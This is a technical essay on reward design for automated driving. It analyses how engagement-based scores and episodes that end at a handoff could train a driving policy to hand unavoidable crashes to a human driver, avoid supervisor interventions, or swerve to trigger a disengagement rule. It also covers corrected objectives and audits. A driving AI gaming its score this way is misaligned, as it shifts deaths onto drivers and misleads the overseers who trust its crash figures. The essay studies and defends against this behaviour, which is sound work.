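The test scenes should include 1,000 unavoidable crashes and 1,000 similar-looking near misses, where hard braking can still prevent a crash. A policy that hands off in both may just be reacting to large obstacles. If it hands off in the unavoidable crashes and brakes in the near misses, it has learned the distinction that the score rewards. Half of the scenes should have an alert driver and half a sleeping one, because a sensible policy would treat them differently.

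Researchers would need to repeat the training, since a single policy might learn the habit by chance. Suppose they trained ten policies on the engagement-based score and ten on the whole-outcome score. If the choice of score made no difference, the chance that all ten policies in the first group and none in the second would learn the habit would be less than 1 in 180,000.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the policies might never have tried a handoff at the right moment during training. The researchers should repeat the experiment with an initial handoff probability of 1% per decision and with several values of β. If the engagement-based policies still kept control and braked, the scoring would give them an incentive to hand off, but this kind of training would not have produced the behaviour. If they handed off, the experiment would show that a driving policy can learn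 to hand off unavoidable crashes, but not that any car on the road has learned to do so.

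## Objectives that remove the reward for a handoff

A designer can remove the incentive to hand off unavoidable crashes without knowing whether policies actually learn to do it. If the score ranks a harmful handoff below keeping control, such a handoff won't help a policy in training or release selection. But the score also has to rank a useful handoff above keeping control, and several obvious corrections can't do both.

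### Checking how a score ranks two choices

Knox and colleagues published eight checks for reward functions in 2021 and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One check compares a crash with staying parked, and they found that seven of nine driving rewards ranked the crash higher.

Four of the checks identify faults. A reward function fails if it rewards the designer's ideas of good driving without safeguards, ranks outcomes differently than people do, accepts too much risk, or has a loophole that policies learn to use. Four more checks identify warning signs. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters, count one twice, or have values set by trial and error, or the description of the training problem may be incomplete. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one described the problem fully, including when an episode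 ends, which is crucial for a handoff.

The ranking check tests whether a score ranks two choices the same way people would, using choices whose ranking people agree on. In the invented fleet's unavoidable crashes, braking and staying in control leads to 0.20 expected deaths, while handing off and crashing leads to 0.50. Nearly everyone would choose to brake and stay in control. At 10,000 points per death, the engagement-based score fails the check because it gives −2,000 for that choice and 0 for handing off.

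A score that punished every handoff would pass this comparison, so one comparison isn't enough. A good score also has to favour a handoff when, for example, a blinded camera makes D_stay 0.10 and an attentive driver would bring D_hand down to 0.02.

The table applies both comparisons to six objectives. It leaves out G, the reward for driving on, which is small next to these penalties.

| Objective | Charge for a handoff | Harmful handoff (0.20 → 0.50) | Useful handoff (0.10 → 0.02) |
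|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based score | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| Whole-outcome score | λ·D_hand | Right | Right |
| Expected-harm charge | λ·D_est, where D_est is an estimate of D_hand | Right if D_est is above 0.20 | Right if D_est is below 0.10 |
| Fixed price | λ·k, the same every time | Right if k is above 0.20 | Right if k is below 0.10 |
| Time rule | No handoff allowed when time is short | Right | Wrong if time is short |
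| Fault-based score | λ·b·D_hand, where b is the system's share of the blame | Right if b is above 0.4 | Right |

The table omits a larger penalty per death because it makes the problem worse. Yet another of Knox and colleagues' checks suggests that driving rewards do need larger penalties. It finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions scored driving at least as high as staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The invented penalty of 10,000 points per death fails this check too, because at one point per kilometre, driving scores higher than staying parked until deaths reach one per 10,000 km.

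Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of driving is worth a dollar, the penalty becomes 11.6 million points per death. This penalty would discourage risk far more strongly, but under an engagement-based score it would also raise the gain from the harmful handoff from 2,000 points to 2.3 million. The designer therefore has to correct which deaths the score counts before raising the penalty.

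### Charging every death of the trip

The whole-outcome score assigns a penalty of λ·D_hand to handing off and λ·D_stay to continuing to drive, so it ranks both examples correctly. It works best in a simulator, where the trip can continue after the handoff and the designer can record every death.

A score that counts every death can still make a system keep control when it should hand over. In the earlier fog example, the expected penalty is one point for driving on and 0.1 for a handoff now. But driving on also earns 20 points that the system would give up by handing off, so it keeps control.

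Giving the system points for the remaining kilometres, no matter who drives them, would correct this. Driving on would then be worth 19 points and handing off 19.9. But the policy would hand back control wherever the human was even slightly safer, and people buy a driving system to drive for them.

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, give a more complete formula. At every step, their total cost includes the consequences of the action, whoever takes it. It adds a cost for whichever agent has control and another for each change of control. Let K be the extra cost, in points, of making the human drive and of changing over. The best policy then hands off when

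λ·(D_stay − D_hand) > K.

In the fog, a handoff lowers the expected penalty for deaths by 0.9 points, so the system hands over if the handoff penalty K is 0.5 and keeps driving if K is 2. The designer has to decide how much risk to accept to avoid disturbing the driver. It is better to make that choice openly by setting K than to let it follow by accident from the reward for kilometres.

The main drawback of a whole-outcome score is noise. The harmful handoff now scores −10,000 half the time and 0 the other half, depending on the driver and on luck. A learning algorithm would need about 18 crashes with each choice for the difference between 0.20 and 0.50 deaths to be twice its standard error. It would need about 70 for the useful handoff, and about 54,000 trips with each choice for the fog, where both risks are tiny.

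The noise is worse when a company compares releases on public roads. Suppose one release's cars drive 10 billion kilometres with the system engaged, causing 20 deaths, and humans drive the same cars another 10 billion kilometres, causing 50. A new release cuts deaths with the system engaged to 15. If deaths occur independently, chance typically shifts the difference between the two releases by about 6 when the company counts only those deaths, and by about 12 when it also counts deaths under human control. Counting both, the company would need nearly four times as much driving to detect the same improvement with the same confidence. A whole-outcome score is therefore much better suited to training in a simulator than to choosing between releases on road data.

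### Charging an estimate of the harm

An expected-harm charge avoids this noise. At the handoff, the designer subtracts λ·D_est, where D_est is an estimate of D_hand, and ignores what happens next. If the estimate is right in every situation, the charge gives the same ranking as the whole-outcome score, and the policy can learn that ranking from far fewer handoffs.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) bases switching on this kind of comparison. Its method calculates the expected future cost under human control and under machine control, and accounts for the cost of switching. In a quadcopter altitude-control task, it achieved a lower cost than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout.

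The method depends on an estimate of how likely the human is to override the machine without being asked for help. An attempt to override is worthwhile only if the human's advantage exceeds the switching penalty divided by that probability. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.01 deaths, the advantage has to exceed 0.011 deaths when the probability is 90%, but 0.1 deaths when it is 10%. Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibrating this probability on real operators to future work.

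An expected-harm charge has a similar weakness. If the designer assumes alert drivers and sets D_est to 0.10 in the fleet's unavoidable crashes, the policy loses 1,000 points for handing off and 2,000 for staying in control. It hands off all 1,000 crashes, and 500 people die, but the penalty covers only 100 deaths.

The estimate of D_hand can do harm even if it is correct on average, because the policy learns to hand off where the estimate is too low, and the errors then no longer cancel. Suppose D_stay is 0.20 and the true D_hand is 0.25 in each of 1,000 crashes. The estimate is 0.15 in 100 of them and about 0.26 in the rest, so it averages 0.25. The policy hands off only in those 100 crashes. Handing off raises the expected deaths in them from 20 to 25, but the score counts only 15.

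Learning the estimate from experience can add to this problem. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm starts without a model of how the humans behave. It assumes the most favourable behaviour that its data still allow, so it tries agents it has little data on. They prove that the gap between its average loss per step and that of the best switching policy shrinks towards zero as it learns. On a road, the same optimism could lead the system to hand the car to drivers because it has little data on them. A designer could assume the least favourable plausible driver instead, but the system would then keep control too often when the driver was alert.

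Their analysis also assumes that people drive the same way after a switch as they otherwise would. The takeover experiments give good reason to doubt this, so an estimate based on ordinary human driving likely overstates how well someone drives just after taking control.

Knox and colleagues' indifference check can reveal when an estimate ignores the driver's state. Suppose expected deaths are 0.20 if the system stays in control, 0.05 if it hands off to an alert driver and 0.65 if it hands off to a sleeping one. A handoff then reduces expected deaths only if the driver is more than 75% likely to be alert, so a good handoff penalty should make the policy switch at 75%. If the penalty uses a single estimate for all drivers, the policy makes the same choice however likely the driver is to be asleep.

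### A fixed price per handoff

A designer who can't estimate D_hand may prefer to subtract a fixed number of points for every handoff. Let the penalty be λ·k, where k is its equivalent in deaths. If we ignore the few points the policy could still earn by driving, it hands off whenever D_stay is above k, regardless of the driver's chances.

The harmful handoff has a D_stay of 0.20, so only a penalty above 0.20 deters it. The penalty would have to be below 0.10 to preserve the useful handoff, which has a D_stay of 0.10. No penalty can do both, and one between 0.10 and 0.20 deters the useful handoff while still allowing the harmful one. The table shows the results for a fleet that meets 100 situations of each kind.

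| Price in deaths (k) | Harmful handoff | Useful handoff | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Hands off | Hands off | 52 |
| 0.15 | Hands off | Keeps control | 60 |
| 0.25 | Keeps control | Keeps control | 30 |
| Best choice each time | Keeps control | Hands off | 22 |

With this mix, the high penalty does best, but it makes the system keep control when it should hand off. A car with a blinded camera would keep steering into the bend because a handoff loses 2,500 points and driving on loses only 1,000. Each useful handoff that the high penalty prevents adds 0.08 deaths, while each harmful handoff that a low penalty allows adds 0.30. If useful handoffs were more than 3.75 times as common as harmful ones, the high penalty would lead to more deaths than the low one.

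D_hand depends on speed, notice and the driver's attention, so the designer can't choose a fixed handoff penalty k that equals it in every situation. A small fixed penalty still makes sense when added to a whole-outcome score, because it then represents only the inconvenience of switching, and deaths are counted separately in the score.

### Forbidding late handoffs

A designer can forbid late handoffs instead of penalizing them. Let T be the predicted time to impact and T_need the time a driver needs to take over safely. The system may give up control on its own only if T is greater than T_need. Otherwise it has to keep braking, and steering where that helps, until the driver takes over or the danger has passed. Even if a crash is unavoidable, it has to keep doing this to make the crash less severe.

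The rule needs no value for λ or D_hand. It also restores the reason to brake. Since the system can't hand off an unavoidable crash by itself, any deaths count against it even under an engagement-based score. UN Regulation No. 157, as reproduced by MarkLines, is similar in spirit because it makes an active system responsible for all situations, including failures.

A long T_need also rules out some useful handoffs. If the camera fails two seconds before a bend, an alert driver may have the best chance of avoiding a crash, but a ten-second rule would forbid the transfer. An exception for faults would help, though it could also allow handoffs by release D, whose software treated disagreement between sensors as a fault. A narrower exception would let the system hand over only the function it had lost, such as steering, while it kept braking.

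The rule also does not discourage handoffs just outside the limit. If T_need is ten seconds, an engagement-based score still rewards handing off a foreseeable danger eleven seconds ahead, much as a counting window rewards handing off just before it opens. The rule therefore works better alongside a whole-outcome score than as a replacement for one.

The designer also has to decide which part of the software predicts T. If the network trained on the score makes the prediction, training could favour networks that predict crashes too late, because a crash the network has not predicted doesn't block a handoff. A separate component, trained only on when crashes happened, would avoid this.

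Banik and Hovakimyan's model has a stricter rule that doesn't depend on time. The machine can ask the human to take over, but it keeps control if the human does nothing. This would prevent the handoff in the lorry scene without forbidding an early request for help. It seems the better rule for a car, provided the system keeps braking while it waits. A startled driver might still accept control with one second left, so the score should count what happens after the handoff.

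### Counting only crashes the system is to blame for

Some people would rather ask who was to blame for a crash than who had control at impact. Let b_stay be the share of the blame that the system gets if it keeps control, and b_hand its share after a handoff. Leaving out G again, the policy hands off when

b_stay·D_stay > b_hand·D_hand.

Scoring crashes by the system's share of blame works well if investigators blame the system fully for a badly timed handoff but not for the driver's later mistakes. The score then keeps the right ranking and loses much of the noise from human driving. If a driver takes over normally, then runs a red light and crashes ten minutes later, the crash doesn't count against the system.

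The result depends on how investigators assign blame. Suppose they blame the system fully for crashes in which it stays in control. The score then deters the harmful handoff only if they also give the system more than 40% of the blame for the deaths that follow the handoff. If they blame whoever had control at impact, b_hand is 0 and the score is the same as the engagement-based one. At Level 2 they might blame the driver in every case, because the driver had a duty to supervise throughout. The score would then give the system no reason to hand off or to brake.

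In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman reports that supporters of fault-based figures for driverless taxis see no reason to penalise a company for a crash its car didn't cause. They also argue that there might be far fewer crashes if every car were a robotaxi and none was ever at fault. The cars' sensors record enough to determine blame, and insurers already have data based on blame.

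Koopman's main objection is that scoring only at-fault crashes gives companies less reason to avoid crashes that other people cause. A car that brakes unexpectedly may often be hit from behind, and the driver behind may be blamed every time. If this doubled the total crash rate, twice as many people could be hurt while the at-fault figure stayed at zero. He also warns that total harm may not fall "as machine learning gets clever at avoiding blame". Handing off before an unavoidable crash would be one way to avoid blame, although Koopman is writing about cars with no driver to hand over to.

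Koopman also doubts that companies can judge their own crashes fairly. In one example, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car, and a person in each vehicle was injured. The company reported that the other driver was mostly at fault, and it didn't count the crash against itself. In another, two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle, which the company described as improperly positioned. A recall later fixed the problem. Courts may be more independent, but they can take years, and companies can settle without admitting fault. Earlier, on his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman had called Cruise's emphasis on at-fault crashes a distraction.

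Counting every crash makes good and mediocre systems look more alike, because the total includes crashes no driver could have avoided. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles involved, so that the shares add up to the real total. By his count, Waymo had accrued 0.47 deaths from two crashes over roughly 160 million km, compared with 0.63 to 0.7 for human drivers. A reader commented under his essay that even a perfect driver would accrue about half the average rate, all of it in crashes that other people caused, so Waymo was closer to perfect than to average. Two crashes are too few to establish whether the reader is right about Waymo.

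Koopman proposes publishing both the total and the at-fault figure, once there is a transparent way to assign blame, because a gap between them could reveal a company shifting blame to other drivers. This would work for the invented fleet. If the system stays in control and gets the blame, both figures are 200 deaths. If it hands off and the drivers get the blame, the at-fault figure falls to 0 while the total rises to 500. For a training reward, though, the total should come first, because reinforcement learning would exploit any rule for assigning blame much faster than a company could.

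### Driving rewards since 2021

Fault-based counting has already entered training through NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges planned driving over a four-second horizon. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives its score as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision, and DAC for staying within the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the time to a possible collision, and C comfort. If an at-fault collision sets NC to 0, a crash of that kind scores 0. A parked car with full marks for everything except progress scores 0.58, so this score passes the ranking check. But NC doesn't penalize a collision that counts as someone else's fault under the benchmark's rules.

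Researchers now use this score as a reward. Sheng et al. (2026) raised a policy's PDMS from 88.50 to 90.19 this way in *ExploreVLA*. The at-fault collision component rose only from 98.74 to 98.82, while the drivable-area component rose from 96.25 to 97.78. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a separate model to predict the score and rewards the policy with the prediction. Errors in how the benchmark counts crashes can therefore affect what the policy learns.

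Some researchers have also removed rewards for matching the designer's ideas of good driving. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that an older reward taught a policy to wait at green lights, because the policy earned points for standing still once the light turned red. They replaced it with a reward of at most 100 points for completing the route. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point. The resulting policy scored 64 on a difficult simulator benchmark, 42 points more than the older method.

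This simpler reward still fails the ranking check, since a crash halfway scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the collision penalty small so that it doesn't discourage a policy that can't yet drive from setting off. Knox and colleagues had suggested avoiding this problem by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. If a designer added a handoff action to this reward and, as with most other endings, gave it no extra penalty, handing off an unavoidable crash would gain one point.

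Other work makes the penalty depend on how bad the crash is. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the common flat penalty, which treats a minor bump like hitting a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, then used a penalty proportional to

0.5 + 0.5·v/v_max,

where v is the speed at impact and v_max the car's top speed. With a top speed of 130 km/h, hitting the lorry at 108 km/h gives 0.92, and braking to 74 km/h first gives 0.78. The policy has a reason to brake even when the crash is unavoidable, as long as it stays in control. Together with new penalties for risky driving, this reward reduced collisions at simulated junctions by an average of 21% compared with baseline rewards.

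Abouelazm and colleagues also end an episode without a penalty when time runs out, so that the policy isn't discouraged from waiting for other cars. This is sensible for a timeout, but if a designer treated a handoff the same way, the policy could avoid the whole collision penalty by handing off.

Some recent papers also keep older kinds of reward. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines rewards for distance and speed with a penalty for leaving the lane centre. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for a successful trip and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle, or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these figures alone, starting a trip scores better than staying parked even if 70% of trips end in a collision with another vehicle. Its rewards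 for speed and progress make it even more lenient towards collisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that designing effective rewards is still an open problem.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks driving objectives by priority instead of adding them up. If preventing deaths came strictly before covering distance, the system in the fog would hand over, because the remaining 20 km could no longer outweigh the added risk. But a strict order would also keep the car parked, since every trip carries some risk. To let it drive, the designer would have to ignore differences in risk below some threshold, and setting that threshold again means deciding how much risk a trip is worth.

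Of these rewards, the one in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) comes closest to penalizing expected harm, through an optional penalty proportional to the expected number of casualties. This penalty is off by default, and the standard reward gives 70% of its weight to preferences learned from human judgements and 30% to fixed safety rules. None of these driving rewards has a separate term for harm after a handoff. A casualty penalty could cover that harm, but only if it were still calculated while a human was driving.

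## Training that continues after the handoff

A designer can score a driving policy on every death during a trip, no matter who is driving, and still train it to hand off unavoidable crashes. This can happen if the simulator stops at the handoff. The crash is then never simulated, so the policy loses no points for it, even though the scoring formula is correct.

### One update to the value of a handoff

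After trying an action, Q-learning and similar algorithms calculate a target and move their estimate of the action's value part of the way towards it. The target is

reward for this step + estimated value of the next situation.

If the episode has ended, the algorithm leaves out the second term. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, describes this for collisions, where a flag marks the collision and removes from the target everything that would have come later. This does little harm if the collision penalty arrives in the same step. But a handoff comes before the crash, so the same flag set at the handoff would remove the penalty too.

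In the invented fleet, 20% of unavoidable crashes are fatal if the system stays in control and brakes, and 50% are fatal if it hands off. With a penalty of 10,000 points per death, staying has an expected score of −2,000. Suppose the algorithm currently estimates the value of a handoff at −3,000, and each update moves that estimate a tenth of the way to the target.

If the handoff ends the episode, the target is 0 and the estimate rises to −2,700. After four such updates it is above −2,000, so handing off already looks better than braking, and it keeps rising towards 0. If the simulation continues, the next situation is a car 30 metres from a lorry with nobody braking. The algorithm learns from simulated crashes that this is worth −λ·D_hand, or −5,000. One update with that target lowers the estimate for the handoff to −3,200, and further updates bring it close to −5,000. (Most algorithms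 also shrink later rewards slightly, which makes almost no difference over one second.)

### True ends and cut-offs

Simulated trips also stop for reasons unrelated to the driving. Designers often limit the number of steps, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* gives 800, 1,000 and 3,000 as examples. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish such a cut-off from a true end, which is part of the task. The learning target at a true end is the reward alone, but at a cut-off the algorithm should add the estimated value of the situation it had reached, because the task would have continued. They recommend adding this value at any early stop that the environment didn't cause.

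Experiments by Pardo and colleagues also show what agents do when a penalty would come just after a true end. In one small task, an agent can stay where it is or jump into a trap. The jump earns one point, and every step in the trap loses one. An agent that knows how much time is left can learn to jump on the last step, so it loses no points in the trap. In another task, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. When the researchers treated the time limit as a cut-off instead of a true end, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million.

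A last-second handoff resembles the jump into the trap, except that the policy also chooses when the episode ends.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between true ends and cut-offs the most consequential implementation detail in the field. Training software makes the distinction easy to record but doesn't determine which kind of ending a handoff is. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, defines a true end as one that depends on the state the agent has reached, and a cut-off as one that depends on time. A handoff depends on the state of the road, so a designer who follows these definitions literally would record it as a true end and count the value of everything after it as 0.

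Recording the handoff as a cut-off removes the 0 but may not replace it with the right number. If the algorithm was trained only on situations where the policy was driving, it will estimate the value of the moment after a handoff as though the system were still braking.

| Treatment of the handoff | Learned value of handing off | Value of staying and braking | Better choice according to the algorithm |
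|---|---|---|---|
| True end | 0 | −2,000 | Hand off |
| Cut-off, valued as if the system were still driving | −2,000 | −2,000 | Neither |
| Simulation continues with the driver in control | −5,000 | −2,000 | Stay and brake |

This kind of cut-off also removes the reason for a useful handoff. In the blinded-camera example, both choices would score −1,000, even though an attentive driver would reduce the expected penalty to 200. Pardo and colleagues say their method needs reliable predictions, and the algorithm can't learn to predict human driving it has never observed.

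In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that imitation learning is biased towards ending episodes too early or too late because of this zero value after the end. They corrected the bias by also learning a reward for the time after the end. On simulated robot-arm tasks, their method learned quickly, while an agent without this correction failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

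This would help less with handoffs. Kostrikov and colleagues represent the time after every ending by the same state, so the system would learn the same value for what follows a handoff whether the driver was alert or asleep. It would in effect apply a fixed penalty to each handoff, and it could not learn the size of that penalty from recordings of manual driving, which contain no handoffs.

A newer experiment isolates the effect of the ending. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft while a supervisor could stop them. In one test, they set the extra reward for interventions to zero throughout, so further training should have left the policy unchanged. But the algorithm treated each stop as a true end, after which the policy could earn no more reward. The policy therefore learned to avoid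 being stopped, and its landings mostly failed. For a driving policy facing an unavoidable crash, an ending would remove a future penalty instead, so the same mistake should make the policy seek the ending.

Pronovost and colleagues solve the problem by treating the stop as a cut-off. That makes sense for an emergency stop, where the designer wants to know how well the policy would have done if it had continued, but for a handoff the designer wants to know how well the driver will do after taking over.

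### A driver for the simulator

To continue the trip after the handoff, the simulator needs a model of a driver who takes time to respond, sometimes doesn't respond at all, and brakes imperfectly. The car's emergency braking also has to stay active.

The response time should vary from one simulated driver to the next. With five seconds' notice, a simulated driver who always took the average time from the phone experiment would stop before the lorry every time, but one real driver in five would not. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that most research on takeovers still reports averages. It also cites earlier reviews, which concluded that evidence-accumulation models are the most promising account of how drivers respond. In these models, evidence of danger builds up over time, and the driver acts once it reaches a threshold. A driver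 would therefore respond faster to a lorry that grows quickly in view than to a distant one, an effect that a single fixed distribution of response times can't reproduce.

Responding is also only the start of a takeover. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, so a simulated driver who drives perfectly from that moment is unrealistically capable. Weaker braking also leaves much less time to respond. With five seconds' notice at 108 km/h, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² must respond within 3.1 seconds to stop in time, while one who brakes at 4 m/s² must respond within 1.25 seconds.

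Handoffs look more dangerous than they are if the simulator leaves out emergency braking, and safer than they are if its emergency braking works better than the real car's.

The table shows what a policy would learn from three simulated drivers. The instant driver does as well in the unavoidable crashes as release B, whose better brake control cut the fatal share to 15%. The other figures are also invented or come from the earlier examples.

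| Simulated driver | Harmful handoff (staying scores −2,000) | Useful handoff (staying scores −1,000) | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds instantly and brakes perfectly | −1,500 | −100 | Hands off both times |
| Never responds | −5,000 | −5,000 | Never hands off |
| Responds as real drivers would | −5,000 | −200 | Hands off only when it helps |

When the simulated driver takes over instantly, the policy hands off all 1,000 unavoidable crashes. These crashes cause 150 deaths in the simulator but would cause 500 on the road. When the simulated driver never responds, the policy keeps control even if its camera is blinded, so 100 such situations lead to 10 deaths instead of the 2 there would be if it handed off.

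The assumed share of drivers who don't respond can by itself determine whether the policy learns to hand off. Suppose a useful handoff leads to 0.02 expected deaths if the driver responds and 0.50 if not, while keeping control leads to 0.10. Handing off is then safer only if fewer than one driver in six fails to respond. A policy trained on an assumed share of 10% would hand off, while one trained on 20% would keep control, and few designers will know the true share that precisely. Letting the policy see whether the simulated driver is watching the road would help.

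The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it ends five seconds after the handoff, later crashes don't count in training, so the system has an incentive to hand off six seconds before a risky slip road. The designer could run the simulation until the danger has passed, or end it earlier and add an estimated value learned from trips that a simulated human drove. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) takes a similar approach for drones, treating an override as an interval within the episode, with some probability at each step that the supervisor hands control back.

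Longer episodes can also cause a problem. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) discusses simulated cars that keep driving after a collision. An untrained policy hits things far more often than it reaches its goal, so it may learn mainly that accelerating is bad. Starting from a policy that already drives well, such as one trained by imitation, should largely avoid this.

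### Results from training with takeovers

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested their switching algorithm on a simulated three-lane road. Each trip lasts ten steps. The penalty is 2 points for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car, whoever is in control. The trip continues after a collision. The machine had trained on roads that started out empty. The simulated human chose lanes from a noisy impression of what lay ahead, and generally did better than the machine in heavy traffic.

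Over 20,000 trips, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues found that the algorithm learned to leave the machine in control in light traffic and switch to the human as traffic increased. When switching and human control carried no penalty, it used the human more often in heavy traffic. Its total penalty also fell further and further below that of either driver alone. A general-purpose learning algorithm did about as well with one human driver, but the specialised algorithm did clearly better with ten drivers, whose trips all contributed to one shared model of the road.

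This is good evidence that a system can learn sensible handoffs when penalties continue to count after the handoff. It is weaker evidence about handoffs at short notice, because the simulated human takes over at the next step without delay. In the lorry scene, such a driver would brake at once. The experiments also used a simple grid, not a real car.

Pronovost and colleagues found that a policy can succeed much less often when its simulated supervisor intervenes late during training. One method subtracted a point for each intervention and specified no other goal. Policies trained this way landed successfully in 62% of attempts when the supervisor intervened immediately, but in only 1% when the supervisor was 32 steps late. A method that also kept the policy close to its original behaviour succeeded in at least 99% of attempts at every delay tested. When the supervisor intervened only if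 the craft descended too fast near the ground, the policy trained only to avoid interventions stayed in the air. A driving policy trained only to avoid takeovers could likewise learn to avoid them without driving well.

Too much help during training can instead teach a policy to rely on that help. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) trained a driving policy in a simulator alongside a mentor that could override it. The learned values reflected how well the policy and mentor did together, so the policy could keep choosing bad actions, such as crossing the road's boundary, and leave the mentor to correct them. To prevent this, the training penalized the policy at the first step of each intervention, based on how much its action differed from the corrected one. The policy's reliance on the mentor is a real version of the problem with the instant driver. In a car, though, the same penalty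 could also discourage the policy from prompting a helpful takeover.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies people who end an agent's control because they dislike how it is behaving. Each bad action makes the person more likely to step in, and once they do, the agent receives no reward for the rest of the episode. In a driving game, including tests with data from real people, the paper's method of predicting these interventions did better than simply adding a penalty for them. All rewards in the paper's model lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never gains by losing control. If a penalty for deaths were added, the agent would gain by losing control before an unavoidable crash.

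Real takeovers can't fully replace simulated ones. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) warns that constant supervision places heavy demands on the people who provide it. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that ordinary drivers can't be expected to intervene as consistently as experts. It would also be unacceptable to let thousands of real drivers crash to learn the effects of late handoffs. Real takeovers are probably better used to check the simulated driver's responses, particularly the slow ones.

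### Separating the handoff decision from the policy

A designer could also let the policy control only steering and speed, and use fixed rules to decide when the car asks the driver to take over and when the system gives up control. Training then can't make a handoff more likely by adjusting the policy's preference for it. Engineers can read and test the rules, and they don't have to trust a simulated driver as much. FSD may already work roughly like this, if its network outputs only steering and acceleration, as Elluswamy described.

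Moving the handoff decision to a separate component does not by itself remove the incentive to hand off unavoidable crashes. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics method, has a separate agent decide when to intervene and when to return control, with a human as backstop, but that agent learns together with the policy. If a carmaker trained a separate handoff component on an engagement-based score, that component would have the same incentive.

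Even with fixed rules, the policy influences when they apply. Suppose a rule ends the system's control when the camera loses the lane markings. Before an unavoidable crash, the policy can brake in a straight line, which leads to 0.20 expected deaths. It can also turn sharply, which has a 10% chance of triggering the rule before impact. If the rule isn't triggered, turning leads to 0.21 expected deaths because the car brakes less well. If the rule is triggered, nobody brakes and turning leads to 0.50 expected deaths.

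| Choice | Real expected deaths | Score if the episode ends at the handoff | Score if the simulation continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 0.200 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Turn sharply | 0.239 | −1,890 | −2,390 |

Turning raises the score whenever

(1 − q)·D_turn < D_stay,

where q is the chance of triggering the rule and D_turn is the expected number of deaths if the turn doesn't trigger it. The policy needs no handoff action and no information about the rule. It only has to turn in some of its training crashes and receive a better score on average.

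Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning tends to ignore overrides, but this doesn't help if the simulator records the rule's disengagement as the true end of an episode. Q-learning would then learn to lose the lane markings.

Engineers can narrow the gap by basing the rules on things the policy can't easily affect, such as a hardware fault or the driver's foot on the brake. Lost lane markings and disagreement between sensors are riskier triggers because steering can cause both. The policy would also gain less from a handoff if the system stopped steering but kept braking. But some useful triggers will always depend on how the car is driven, so the simulation should still continue after a handoff that the policy didn't choose.

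## Audits that could reveal a handoff timed to the score

A designer can correct a reward before training starts, but anyone who suspects that cars already on the road time their handoffs to improve a score has to examine crash records or the software itself. The five tests below could help, and are listed from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the crash rate with other counting windows | Time from disengagement to impact for every crash | The developer, or a regulator with the logs |
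| Look for a surplus of crashes just outside the window | The same times, measured finely, for thousands of crashes | The developer, or a regulator with the logs |
| Compare all trips of equipped cars | Every crash and all distance driven, whoever had control | The developer; insurers and outside researchers roughly |
| Replay crashes with the handoff disabled | Sensor logs, the released software and a simulator | The developer, with a regulator checking |
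| Change the counting rule in training | The training system | The developer, with an outside auditor setting the terms |

### What the records contain

Nearly every new car has an event data recorder, which stores the car's speed, braking and throttle position just before a crash. US rules have required these recorders to cover the last five seconds, with two readings a second. Tesla also uses a five-second window to decide which crashes to count, so a handoff six seconds before impact would fall outside the count and happen before the required recording begins.

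NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) cites research that found five seconds of recording often too short for crashes at junctions or where a car leaves the road. The agency has extended the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Carmakers said this would need more memory and backup power, so NHTSA gave them more time. A quarter of a large carmaker's new cars must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Even then, the recording will leave out the first ten seconds of NHTSA's 30-second window.

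Speed and braking data also don't show who was driving. A group from the engineering body IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt the IEEE standard for a separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records whether a human or the machine was driving. This would be more useful for auditing handoffs than a longer recording of the pedals.

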